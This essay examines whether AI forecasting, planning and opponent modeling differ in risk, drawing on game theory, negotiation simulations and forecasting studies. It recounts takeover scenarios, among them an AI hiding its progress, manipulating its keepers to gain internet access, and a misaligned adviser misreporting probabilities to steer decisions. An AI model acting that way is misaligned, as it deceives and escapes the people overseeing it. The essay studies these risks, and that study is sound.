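# Forecasting world events versus modeling opponents: which strategic abilities of AI carry more risk

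## The three abilities and the claim that they carry different risks

Strategic reasoning means choosing what to do when the result depends on uncertain events and on other people's choices. Governments and firms do this, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly do too. It draws on three abilities that people don't usually distinguish in everyday conversation: estimating how likely events are, planning over a long period, and working out what other people think and how they will react. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about whether these abilities are equally risky, and therefore about whether developers should treat them alike when deciding what to advance.

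A government might face a threat from a larger neighbor to sanction its steel exports unless it repeals a law. The finance ministry wants to know how likely the sanctions are, because at 10% it would wait and at 80% it would start borrowing now. Its officials estimate a 35% chance within six months, which they might get just from how often governments have carried out similar threats. The cabinet needs a two-year plan to find other buyers, build the port terminal those buyers require, keep talks going, and avoid running out of money before the terminal opens. The foreign minister wants to know whether the neighbor's leader expects the government to give in, whether he cares about the law or just wants a quarrel before an election, and whether he would back down or hold firm if the government imposed a tariff of its own.

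A finance ministry needs world forecasting, which means giving calibrated probabilities to events such as elections, price changes or epidemics. A cabinet needs long-horizon planning, which means choosing a long sequence of actions to reach a distant result, where the early steps cost money and bring no benefit unless the later ones succeed. A foreign minister needs theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what another agent knows, believes and wants, and what it will do as a result. Theory of mind is called opponent modeling when it is used to predict how a particular rival will act or react in order to choose a better reply.

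Reading a mind is also different from changing it. Persuasion is changing someone's belief or choice by communication, and manipulation is doing so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. The foreign minister could use her reading of the leader for either. She would be persuading him if she wrote him a frank letter about what sanctions would cost his own steel users, and manipulating him if she leaked a forged intelligence report that played on his fear of a coup.

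The abilities are hard to separate even in this small case. The question about the tariff calls for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event given that some other event or action takes place. Here the event is the leader's decision. An official could estimate that probability from past frequencies, without knowing how the leader thinks, or from a close study of him.

### Scoring a forecast

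Forecasting is the easiest of the three abilities to score. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

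Forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the true chance. Suppose the true chance of sanctions is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90%, perhaps to get the cabinet's attention, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce, and the second is a penalty for misstating the chance, which is zero only when *q* = *p*.

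Calibration alone is not very useful. If governments carry out fifty of a hundred threats of sanctions, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but tells a ministry nothing about which threats are serious. Another forecaster might say 80% for fifty of the threats, of which forty are carried out, and 20% for the other fifty, of which ten are. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.16 rather than 0.25 (lower is better) because she can partly distinguish the serious threats from the others.

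The same arithmetic works for a prediction of the leader's next move once he has made it, but not for a claim about what he believed, which may never be known. It works badly for a two-year plan, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck and the two years cannot be repeated.

### Who acts on the answer

The risk an ability carries depends a good deal on whether the AI system is an adviser or an agent. An adviser reports to a person who decides, while an agent acts on its own choices. A system that gives the finance minister a forecast of 35% is an adviser. If she gives it a trading account and tells it to protect the country's reserves, it becomes an agent, though its forecasting has not changed. Writing about very advanced AI has mostly been about agents. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, criticized this focus. It described actual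 AI systems as quite unlike minds and started from the services they provide by performing tasks.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment concerns a system's tendencies, which are separate from its abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with human cognition, also treats such tendencies as something to evaluate separately from ability. But a misaligned system's abilities determine how much it could do before somebody stopped it, so the difference between forecasting events and inferring what others are thinking might matter for safety.

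One view is that developers should advance forecasting and hold back the modeling of minds, because forecasting mostly helps people make decisions, while modeling minds mostly helps an agent get its way. A good forecast of an epidemic is useful to nearly everyone who reads it, and one hospital's use of it takes little away from the next. A good model of a voter, a regulator or the engineer who can switch the system off is most useful to somebody who wants that person to do what they otherwise would not.

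Writing on the dangers of advanced AI partly supports the second half of this claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats persuasion as a useful skill for an AI agent with its own goals, and compares a superhuman persuader to an adult who talks a child into something bad for the child. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) goes further and argues that psychological modeling and social manipulation would serve almost any final goal, so a very advanced system would have reason to acquire them.

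But the danger in both arguments comes from more than modeling minds. In the first, the adult has an advantage over the child because of greater knowledge, better reasoning, skill at psychological manipulation and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. Of these, only skill at manipulation is clearly about reading people. In the second, the hypothetical system combines psychological modeling with prediction and intervention, so forecasting is part of the danger.

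Limiting an AI to giving advice isn't complete protection either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions that an AI could slightly nudge a person who is choosing between two actions toward the one that suits its plan. A misaligned adviser to the finance minister could do that by reporting a probability of 55% when its honest estimate was 35%. The Brier score would tend to expose this habit over hundreds of forecasts, but not in a single decision.

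The opposite view is that these are one ability under several names. Most events that governments want forecasts of are things people do, so a system that forecasts them well must have learned a lot about people. A planner has to predict the consequences of each step, including how others will respond. If this view is right, building better forecasters also means building better models of people, and no one can follow the advice to advance one and hold back the other.

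### Advancing one ability before another

That advice is a case of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it as a principle for technology in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply it to AI and list forecasting tools first among their examples of applications worth accelerating. They argue that AI moves fast enough for a speedup of a few months to matter, though they do not expect anyone to bring a technology forward by decades. A small push can change the order in which abilities arrive, so that a protective one is in use before the danger it addresses.

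Such a policy can work on forecasting and mind modeling only if the abilities differ in whom they help and progress on one leaves the other roughly unchanged. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt touch on the second condition in a footnote, where they say that training a system to do well on one measure may raise its ability on other tasks, and that the best measures for their purpose are those with the least spillover. They add that some spillover does not cancel the benefit. So the policy can still work if the abilities overlap a fair amount, but it fails if training a system to forecast improves its modeling of minds about as fast as its forecasting.

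Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also observe that a single group can usually speed up a helpful application on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one more often needs agreement among many. Their list of applications to accelerate complicates the simple version of the claim. Besides forecasting, it includes automated negotiation, to help countries and AI companies find deals that each side prefers to a race. A negotiating tool would probably need a good idea of what each side wants and would accept to do that. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do warn that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power.

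### Where the division comes from

The distinction between forecasting and reading people predates both today's AI systems and the official lists of dangerous abilities that companies and governments now keep. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*.

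On this list, forecasting is part of strategizing, along with strategic planning, setting priorities and analysis in pursuit of a distant goal. Social and psychological modeling is part of social manipulation, along with rhetoric and persuasion. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) lists the same skills, including forecasting, in its summary of the book.

Bostrom therefore separates forecasting from modeling minds, but he does not treat forecasting as safe. He groups it with planning under strategizing, which he says is useful for achieving distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition. In his takeover story, the AI uses strategizing to make a long-term plan that includes hiding its progress, and social manipulation if it has to persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet. In Kaindl and Ferdigg's version of his thought experiment about a machine whose only goal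 is to make paperclips, the machine might begin by predicting the stock market to pay for its factories. At that stage, the misaligned machine is forecasting world events and has not had to manipulate anyone.

He also thought it conceivable, but not certain, that a system could have some of the powers and lack others. Building a machine with any one of them seemed to him about as hard as building general intelligence, and a system with one might use it to gain the rest. Elsewhere in the book, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* notes, he treats prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning as a single skill. The guide to his chapter lists a related question for further research, whether an agent could be good at predicting economies and bad at predicting astronomical events. Supporters of both views can therefore cite him. His list shows that forecasting and social modeling are useful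 in different ways to an AI that seeks power, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one ability without the other.

Other classifications group these abilities differently. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, and forecasting is not one of them. Planning falls under "executive functions", the abilities that support goal-directed behavior, while social cognition is one of two composite faculties, which draw on several of the basic ones. On this scheme, a system that improved at reasoning and learning would be better equipped to understand people, though the framework does not specify how much its understanding would improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, groups abilities that the claim would separate. Its term "strategic competence" covers anticipating how others will respond, allocating resources, revising plans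 and adapting when first attempts fail. The analysis also cautions that an error can have enormous consequences without any planning against human opposition, a caution that applies whether the abilities are grouped or separated.

### Tools that mix the three

In February 2026 the research organization Forethought published *Design sketches*, which describes three AI tools for helping people see what is coming. With the first, a person types a question about the future as they would type a web search. The system turns it into questions precise enough to settle later, looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent news and returns probabilities. Forethought considers a basic version already within reach and current AI forecasters comparable to strong human ones. It expects steady improvement because the eventual outcomes provide a training signal.

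The second tool lets a user describe a situation and a possible action, then runs hundreds of simulations in ordinary language. Simulated actors make decisions like players in a role-playing game, and a "game master" program judges the results. The system then reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change would have mattered. The third tool automates open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. A reader could click on a politician's statement and get an account of the likely incentives behind it.

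Only the first of these is forecasting in the narrow sense, and even it would often have to predict what people will do. The scenario tool has to simulate decision-makers, and the intelligence tool has to infer motives. In the sanctions case, the government could use the three tools to get the 35% forecast, test the two-year plan and infer the motives of the neighbor's leader. Forethought presents all three as aids to human judgment, so on its account, modeling people can help the public as well as an agent that wants something from the people it models. If many people have access to similar analyses, pushing a false story or profiting from knowing what others do not becomes harder.

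Forethought also says the tools could do harm as well as good, and names two misuses. The tools could make it easier for people to scheme for their own benefit at the expense of the wider world. And if buying more computing power keeps making the tools better, those who can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmaneuver or manipulate others. The second misuse counts against any neat division of the abilities, because the advantage comes from foresight.

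Forethought's best guess is still that the tools would do more good than harm, though it calls this a judgment call worth revisiting. The guess depends heavily on who gets the tools. They are most likely to help if they are widely available, but Forethought expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organizations, with the public benefiting mostly indirectly, through things like search engines and news reports. In the sanctions case, the larger neighbor could probably afford more computing power, and it could use the same tools on the cabinet that is trying to understand its leader.

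## Game theory: who gains from a better forecast and who gains from a better model of an opponent

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can test the claim that forecasts mostly help people while models of minds mostly help an agent gain an advantage over them, because in a small enough example we can calculate exactly what each party gains and loses. Small changes reverse the result in two simple cases that otherwise seem to support the claim, a farmer worried about frost and a player of rock-paper-scissors.

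### A forecast of frost

A farmer can cover a crop for the night, which costs 10 in labor and fuel, or leave it uncovered and lose 40 if there is a frost. Frost comes on 30% of nights. Leaving the crop uncovered therefore loses an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 a night, so a farmer with no forecast does best to cover it every night.

With a calibrated forecast, she learns that the chance of frost is 60% on half the nights and 0% on the rest. On the 60% nights an uncovered crop would cost her 24 on average, so she covers it and pays 10. On the other nights she pays nothing. Her average cost falls from 10 to 5, and nobody loses. Other farmers are no worse off, because she brings the same crop to market as before. A neighbor who reads the same forecast can also save 5.

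The forecast is valuable only because it changes what she does. Covering the crop pays whenever the chance of frost is above 10/40, or 25%. If the forecast said 33% on half the nights and 27% on the rest, it would be calibrated and slightly informative but useless to her, since she would cover the crop every night anyway. A perfect forecast would cut her average cost to 3 a night, because she would cover it only on the 30% of nights with frost. A dishonest forecast could leave her worse off than no forecast. If an adviser told her 20% on the nights when the true chance was 60%, she would never cover the crop and would lose an average of 12 a night.

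### A model of an opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner of each round takes one point from the loser and neither player gains in a tie. One player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who has noticed this can play paper every time. Paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter of them, so the opponent gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, and the first player loses the same amount.

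The cautious alternative is equilibrium play, a strategy chosen so that no rival can profit by changing its own. Here it means choosing among the three moves at random with equal chances. Whatever the rival does, an equilibrium player wins, loses and ties a third of the rounds each, for an average of 0. She doesn't need to know anything about her rival, but she can't profit from his tendency to play rock.

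Exploitation means departing from equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's predictable mistakes. But it also makes the exploiter predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays paper loses every round to a rival who foresees this and plays scissors.

Other strategies fall in between. A player who chooses rock a third of the time, paper half the time and scissors a sixth of the time earns about 0.083 a round from the rock-lover, and loses at most 0.167 a round on average to a rival who has worked out her strategy. Her profit is a third of what she would earn by always playing paper, and her largest average loss is a sixth as big. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) generalizes this compromise. The player sets a floor, the worst average result she will accept, and considers only strategies that meet it against every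 possible rival. If her model of the rival is wrong, she may earn less, but her average result won't drop below the floor.

A player can sometimes exploit an opponent with almost no risk. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), the computer scientists Ganzfried and Sandholm found algorithms that exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing, on average, at least the result that equilibrium play would guarantee. These algorithms rely on "gifts", which are mistakes that hurt the opponent's average result even against equilibrium play. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because equilibrium play is random and no move loses to it on average. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that in repeated games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can exploit weak strategies with "essentially no expected risk". The risk of being exploited in return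 therefore gives a capable system little reason to leave predictable opponents alone.

### The same abilities with the interests changed

In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, whatever one side gains the other loses. A forecast does just as much harm in this setting as a model of the opponent. Suppose a trader knows only that frost comes on 30% of nights, and buys and sells contracts at 12 that pay 40 if there is frost. A speculator with the farmer's forecast buys a contract when the chance of frost is 60%, which makes it worth 24, and sells one when the chance is 0%, which makes it worth nothing. He makes an average of 12 a night from the trader without knowing anything about how the trader thinks. If everyone had the forecast, the price would move to 24 or 0 and he would make nothing, but the farmer would still save her 5.

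Modeling another person can also help both sides. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda from Oxford and DeepMind, gives an example in which two researchers, here called Ruth and Carl, each choose a topic to work on. Each cell gives Ruth's payoff and then Carl's.

| | Carl chooses topic C | Carl chooses topic D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth chooses topic C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
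| **Ruth chooses topic D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Ruth is happy with either topic as long as they work together. Carl prefers C whatever she does. If Ruth knows nothing about him and thinks he is equally likely to choose either, she expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so she chooses D. Carl chooses C, so she gets 0 and he gets 0.5. If she understands what he wants, she predicts that he will choose C and joins him, and both get 1. Like the paper player, Ruth predicts the other person's move and chooses the best reply, but here the other person also gains from the prediction.

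AI agents already lose value in negotiations by modeling their partners poorly. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 simulated negotiations in which the experimenters knew what each agent wanted. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared, and in 76.6% of deals they missed the issue on which their interests matched perfectly. They were better at predicting what their partner would say it believed than at working out the facts behind it, and their guesses about the partner's preferences shifted with their own stake. More accurate models of their partners could have made both sides better off.

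In all four cases, whether anyone loses depends on whether the parties' interests conflict, not on the ability itself. This is the main problem with ranking the two abilities by risk. Forecasting could still be safer in practice if people and AI systems mostly use forecasts in situations like the farmer's and models of minds in situations like rock-paper-scissors, but game theory can't show whether they do.

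### When a strong player needs no model of its opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any rival, even one who knows the strategy, and no strategy can guarantee a better one. Dafoe and colleagues add that these strategies are interchangeable, so if a game has several equilibria, a player can pick a strategy from any of them without worrying about which one the rival has in mind.

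In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play only breaks even on average. It does much better in a complicated game such as poker, because human players make many mistakes that lose them money even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit those mistakes. A program that comes close enough to equilibrium play can therefore beat the best people without studying any of them, as poker programs have done. Limiting an AI system's ability to model opponents would do little to stop it from winning such games.

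The guarantee fails in bargaining. Suppose two people each demand a share of 100. If the demands add up to no more than 100, each gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. An even split is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing only their own demand, and so is a 70–30 split in either direction. But if each aims for the 70–30 split that favors them, both demand 70 and get nothing. No demand guarantees any payment, because the other person might demand everything. To do well, a bargainer has to predict what this particular person expects and will accept.

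It also fails with three or more players, even when the game is zero-sum overall. Suppose three people each put in 30 and decide by majority vote how to divide the 90. Two of them can agree to take 45 each, and the third can then do nothing to save her 30. Her best protection is to foresee who is likely to side with whom and make an offer first. This is why researchers use the board game Diplomacy, with its seven players and shifting alliances, to test modeling of others. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a cautious way to play such games, but it still requires a model of each opponent. The player assumes that each opponent follows that model with some probability and otherwise plays their best reply.

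Most situations are more like bargaining than like rock-paper-scissors. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, if each side only ranks the outcomes from best to worst, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They also think pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world, yet AI research has given it disproportionate attention. In their citation analysis, around 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

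Opponent modeling matters least in pure two-player conflict, where a strong enough player can do without it, and most where interests partly overlap. An AI system that could not model people would negotiate poorly, because it would miss deals that help both sides as well as chances to take advantage of the other side.

### What I think you think

The people an agent tries to model are often trying to model it too. Game theorists describe this in levels. A level-0 player does not think about other players, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

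In the standard illustration, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player picks about 22 and a level-3 player about 15. If everyone is perfectly rational, knows that everyone else is, and so on without end, they all pick 0, which is the equilibrium.

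When people try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, they usually don't pick the equilibrium answer, 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) notes that the most common human answers are at levels 1 and 2 of reasoning. If the average is 30, the target is 20, so someone who has worked out the equilibrium and picks 0 will lose to a less sophisticated player who picks 22. The best strategy is to reason exactly one step further than the others, which requires an accurate idea of how far they go.

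An AI system that reasons better does not automatically predict people better. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger language models reason more deeply in this game and that, past some size, they move toward the equilibrium and away from what people do. If that is right, such a model would do worse against people unless it also had a good understanding of how they play.

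### How much the higher levels help

Three researchers at the University of Groningen have studied this in simulations where they could set each agent's level exactly. Their lowest-level agents learn a little more than level-0 players in the guessing game do. In contests, they observe a rival's past behavior and predict that it will continue. A first-level agent predicts its rival's move by working out what it would do in the rival's place, a second-level agent assumes that the rival is predicting its moves in the same way, and so on. The higher-level agents can fall back on a lower level if it predicts better.

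In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had these agents play rock-paper-scissors, two five-move variants of it and a bidding game that required planning over several rounds. First-level agents clearly beat agents with no theory of mind, and second-level agents clearly beat first-level ones. Third-level agents gained only a little more, and a fourth level added almost nothing. One reason was that a second-level agent's predictions all fail against a third-level agent, so it keeps changing its strategy and becomes hard to predict. In further rock-paper-scissors runs, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering what their rival had done than from representing what it thought. A record of how often an opponent has made each move can therefore be enough to exploit it in a simple game.

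Theory of mind was more useful in a game of pure cooperation, though more of it was not always better. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender who knows where two tokens should end up on a small grid and a receiver who does not. The sender can communicate only by moving its own token. Two agents without theory of mind failed 771 times on average before they could communicate every goal, because after a failure the sender expected the receiver to react to the same moves in the same way, while the receiver concluded that the moves must mean something else. Failures fell to 49 when only the receiver had first-level theory of mind, but rose to 139 when both agents had it. When senders preferred routes that passed through the receiver's target, as human players tend to do, a second-level sender and a first-level receiver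 never failed.

Too much reasoning about the other side can also destroy cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If they play ten rounds, both have reason to betray in the last one, because they can't be punished afterward. A player who realizes this has no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this argument works only if the players reason through enough levels of what each knows about the other's knowledge. Players who reason through fewer levels may keep cooperating.

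In negotiation, which combines cooperation and conflict, modeling the other side has mixed results. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated pairs of agents trading colored chips. Each agent needed chips to reach a goal that its partner did not know. Agents without theory of mind could reach good deals, but each did better by adjusting more slowly to its partner, and negotiations failed when neither adjusted at all. A first-level agent prevented that failure by considering its partner's goals, but a partner without theory of mind then got the larger share of the gains. Second-level agents got the larger share when negotiating with first-level agents and split the gains about evenly with each other. The simulations did not show that theory of mind directly raised the total gain.

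In that study, agents at lower levels made offers that they expected their partner to accept, but second-level agents sometimes made offers that they expected it to reject, because they thought the offer would change its beliefs and draw out a better counteroffer. The second-level agents were not lying, but an agent that can predict how its actions will change someone's beliefs can choose its actions for that effect.

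Second-level agents didn't take advantage of people, however. When 27 students played against the agents, the students scored 60 points more than agents with no theory of mind, 50 points less than first-level agents, and about the same as second-level ones. The students' offers looked more like second-level reasoning when they faced a second-level agent, though nobody had told them the agents differed.

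A later study clarifies when an agent needs a theory of mind. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) simulated two bidders competing to trade with a third player. When the same situation came up every time, a bidder without theory of mind gained 14.8 points on average, and a bidder with first-level theory of mind gained 16.8 against the same competition. When the board, the chips and the goals changed every time, the bidder without theory of mind gained 0 and the first-level bidder gained 22.0. Past frequencies are a good guide in a stable world, but in a new situation an agent does better if it can work out what others want. In the sanctions case, an official could rely on the record of past threats if the current one resembled them, but would otherwise need to study the neighbor's leader more closely.

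In the stable setting, most of the benefit of better modeling went to the third player, because the two bidders used their understanding to outbid each other. When both bidders rose from no theory of mind to the second level, each one's gain fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4 points, while the third player's rose from 21.4 to 28.1.

These agents were simple and the games were small, so the exact numbers would not carry over to people and AI systems. The limit on useful depth is more informative. De Weerd and colleagues cite estimates that people take on average between 0.5 and 1.5 steps of this kind of reasoning, so an agent would not need much depth to get ahead of a typical person and would gain little by going much deeper. But an AI system could have a large advantage without thinking in more levels than a person, by knowing much more about that person.

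### Understanding for cooperation and for deception

Dafoe and colleagues want AI research to pay more attention to cooperation, and they list understanding others first among the abilities it requires. They also acknowledge that understanding a person's weaknesses helps someone who wants to coerce them. An agent that learns to send believable messages and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones has learned much of what it needs to deceive others. The ability to make believable promises also helps in making believable threats.

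They still expect better cooperative abilities to do more good than harm if many parties share them. They argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel, just as two chess players who both train end up about as evenly matched as before. Gains in cooperation add up, because each party benefits when others become better partners. They say this argument works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything.

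The condition that many parties share the abilities is hard to meet. Gains in coercion cancel only if the people on the other side improve too. An AI system might come to understand people much better than they understand it, and then its gains would not cancel, just as the player who chooses rock too often keeps losing until he learns to see what his opponent is doing. The speculator's private forecast of frost creates the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to give the other side the information.

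Dafoe and colleagues therefore ask whether some abilities favor cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is skill at communicating through messages that don't themselves change anyone's payoffs, since a listener who gains nothing from them can ignore them. Another is the ability to make commitments that bind several parties, such as contracts, since commitments that one side makes alone work just as well for threats. They don't list understanding other people as a candidate. They also suspect that agents may learn to cooperate best when groups of them compete, which would make it hard to train the cooperative skills without the coercive ones.

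## Arguments that forecasting, planning and modeling people cannot be kept apart

Dafoe and colleagues suspected that developers would find it hard to train cooperative skills without also training coercive ones. There are similar doubts about whether forecasting can be separated from planning and modeling people. A system may need to understand people to predict events well, and a little extra code may turn it into a planner. It may also learn to bring about the events it predicts. Some researchers add that any system that understands people is close to manipulating them. If these doubts are justified, a policy of advancing forecasting alone cannot work.

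### Predicting what people will decide

A system can often forecast sanctions or strikes without understanding the people who decide on them, because people in similar situations tend to do similar things. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school curriculum with a small team. The others estimated that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one experienced member to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The record of other teams gave the better forecast, and using it required no insight into how this team thought.

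Conflicts are a harder test because each side reacts to the other. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong wrote short accounts of real disputes, usually with the names changed, and asked people to pick the actual decision from a list of three to six. One account described a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria sent troops to their border after a new Syrian dam cut the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq. In another, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. Random guessing would be right 28% of the time on average.

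Unaided judgment barely beat guessing at predicting decisions in conflicts. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) found that students and game theorists were each right 31% of the time, and that the more experienced game theorists did no better than the rest. For *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to consider how each party would see the situation before predicting what it would do. This did not help either. The students were right 33% of the time and a group of naval postgraduates 31%.

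Two other methods did much better. In simulated interaction, students played the parties and dealt with one another face to face, and Green took their decision as the forecast. In structured analogies, experts listed past cases, rated each one's similarity to the dispute, and matched its outcome to one of the dispute's possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each dispute.

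| Dispute | Guessing | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Experts using analogies | Students acting the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Athletes' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Appliance sales in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Factory investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
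| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **46** | **62** |

Experts who used analogies to past cases beat guessing by 18 percentage points, and students who acted out the roles beat it by 34, so past cases provided about half of the improvement. The comparison is rough, because the two groups differed and there were only eight disputes. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and knew the closest one from direct experience were right 60% of the time, nearly as often as the role-players. But past cases can mislead. In the telecoms takeover, analogies did much worse than guessing, while acting out the roles still helped.

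Base rates, the frequencies of past outcomes, are often enough for a decent forecast, but the best forecasts of conflicts seem to require working out how people will respond to one another. A developer who trained a system only for accuracy on such questions would be rewarding it for learning to predict those responses.

A forecasting system would still need only fairly general knowledge of people. The students who played Iraqi and Syrian officials knew nothing about the real ones and were right 90% of the time. They needed a sense of how people in that position behave. An agent trying to manipulate a particular regulator would gain a lot from knowing that regulator, but forecasting may require much less knowledge of specific individuals.

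### From a forecast to a plan

People can also use role-playing to compare courses of action. *Role Playing* (2020) describes an exercise in which senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam. They concluded that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was better than either. The president chose limited bombing, and it failed. The officers had in effect made three conditional forecasts, and choosing the strategy with the best predicted result would have been the start of a plan.

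A computer can do the same with many more options. In the sanctions case, suppose the cabinet has ten possible moves each month for six months, which makes a million sequences. A program could use a forecasting system to estimate how likely the neighbor is to drop its threat after each sequence, then return the one that makes this most likely. The forecasting system would only have estimated probabilities, but the program as a whole would have made a six-month plan. If the moves included ways of misleading the neighbor's leader, the program would have chosen them whenever they raised the probability.

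Web agents, programs that use websites on someone's behalf, already work much like this. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes an agent in which one model proposes several actions, a second predicts the result of each, and a third scores the predicted results against the task. The agent then takes the action with the highest score. It performed significantly better when given a better-trained predictor, even though the other two models stayed the same.

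An agent may not even need a separate predictor. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) presents an agent in which language models both predict the results of actions and score them. Predicting an action's result before taking it is useful on real websites because many actions, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. On simulated websites, the agent was competitive with a method that searches through sequences of actions, and was four to five times more efficient.

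The goal, the search and the power to act remain outside the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly distinguishes between an AI system's intelligence, its drive to pursue goals and its range of possible actions. A language model trained only to match the patterns of human text has no goal in this sense, and developers usually add one through further training.

A forecaster does lack a planner's goal, search procedure and power to act, but these are easy to add. The goal can be a sentence, the search a short loop of code, and the power to act a password. The predictor is by far the hardest part to build, so whether a good forecaster becomes a planner depends mostly on who can use it and what they connect it to. A person who asks it for advice supplies all three missing parts herself. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the resulting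 problem of who gets access to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Such an AI is still a powerful resource, and its advice might give a country that seems to be defending itself enough information to sabotage the other side first.

However, a good forecaster is not necessarily a good long-horizon planner. If it predicts each step of a plan correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict all 20 steps of a plan correctly only about 36% of the time. A planner can reduce this problem by reassessing the situation after each step, but not when an early mistake is irreversible. Searching also magnifies errors, because a program that compares a million plans tends to pick one whose chances of success the forecaster has overestimated. A forecaster that is reliable on the questions people normally ask could therefore be badly wrong about the chosen plan.

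Developers can build a forecaster that does not plan, but any general planner they build will also be able to forecast. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose their actions partly at random.

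The theorem does not imply that every planner must model people. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, a world model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A robot that sorts parcels can plan its movements without modeling what voters want. But the more an agent's goals depend on people's reactions, the less it can plan without modeling people.

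### Forecasts that cause what they predict

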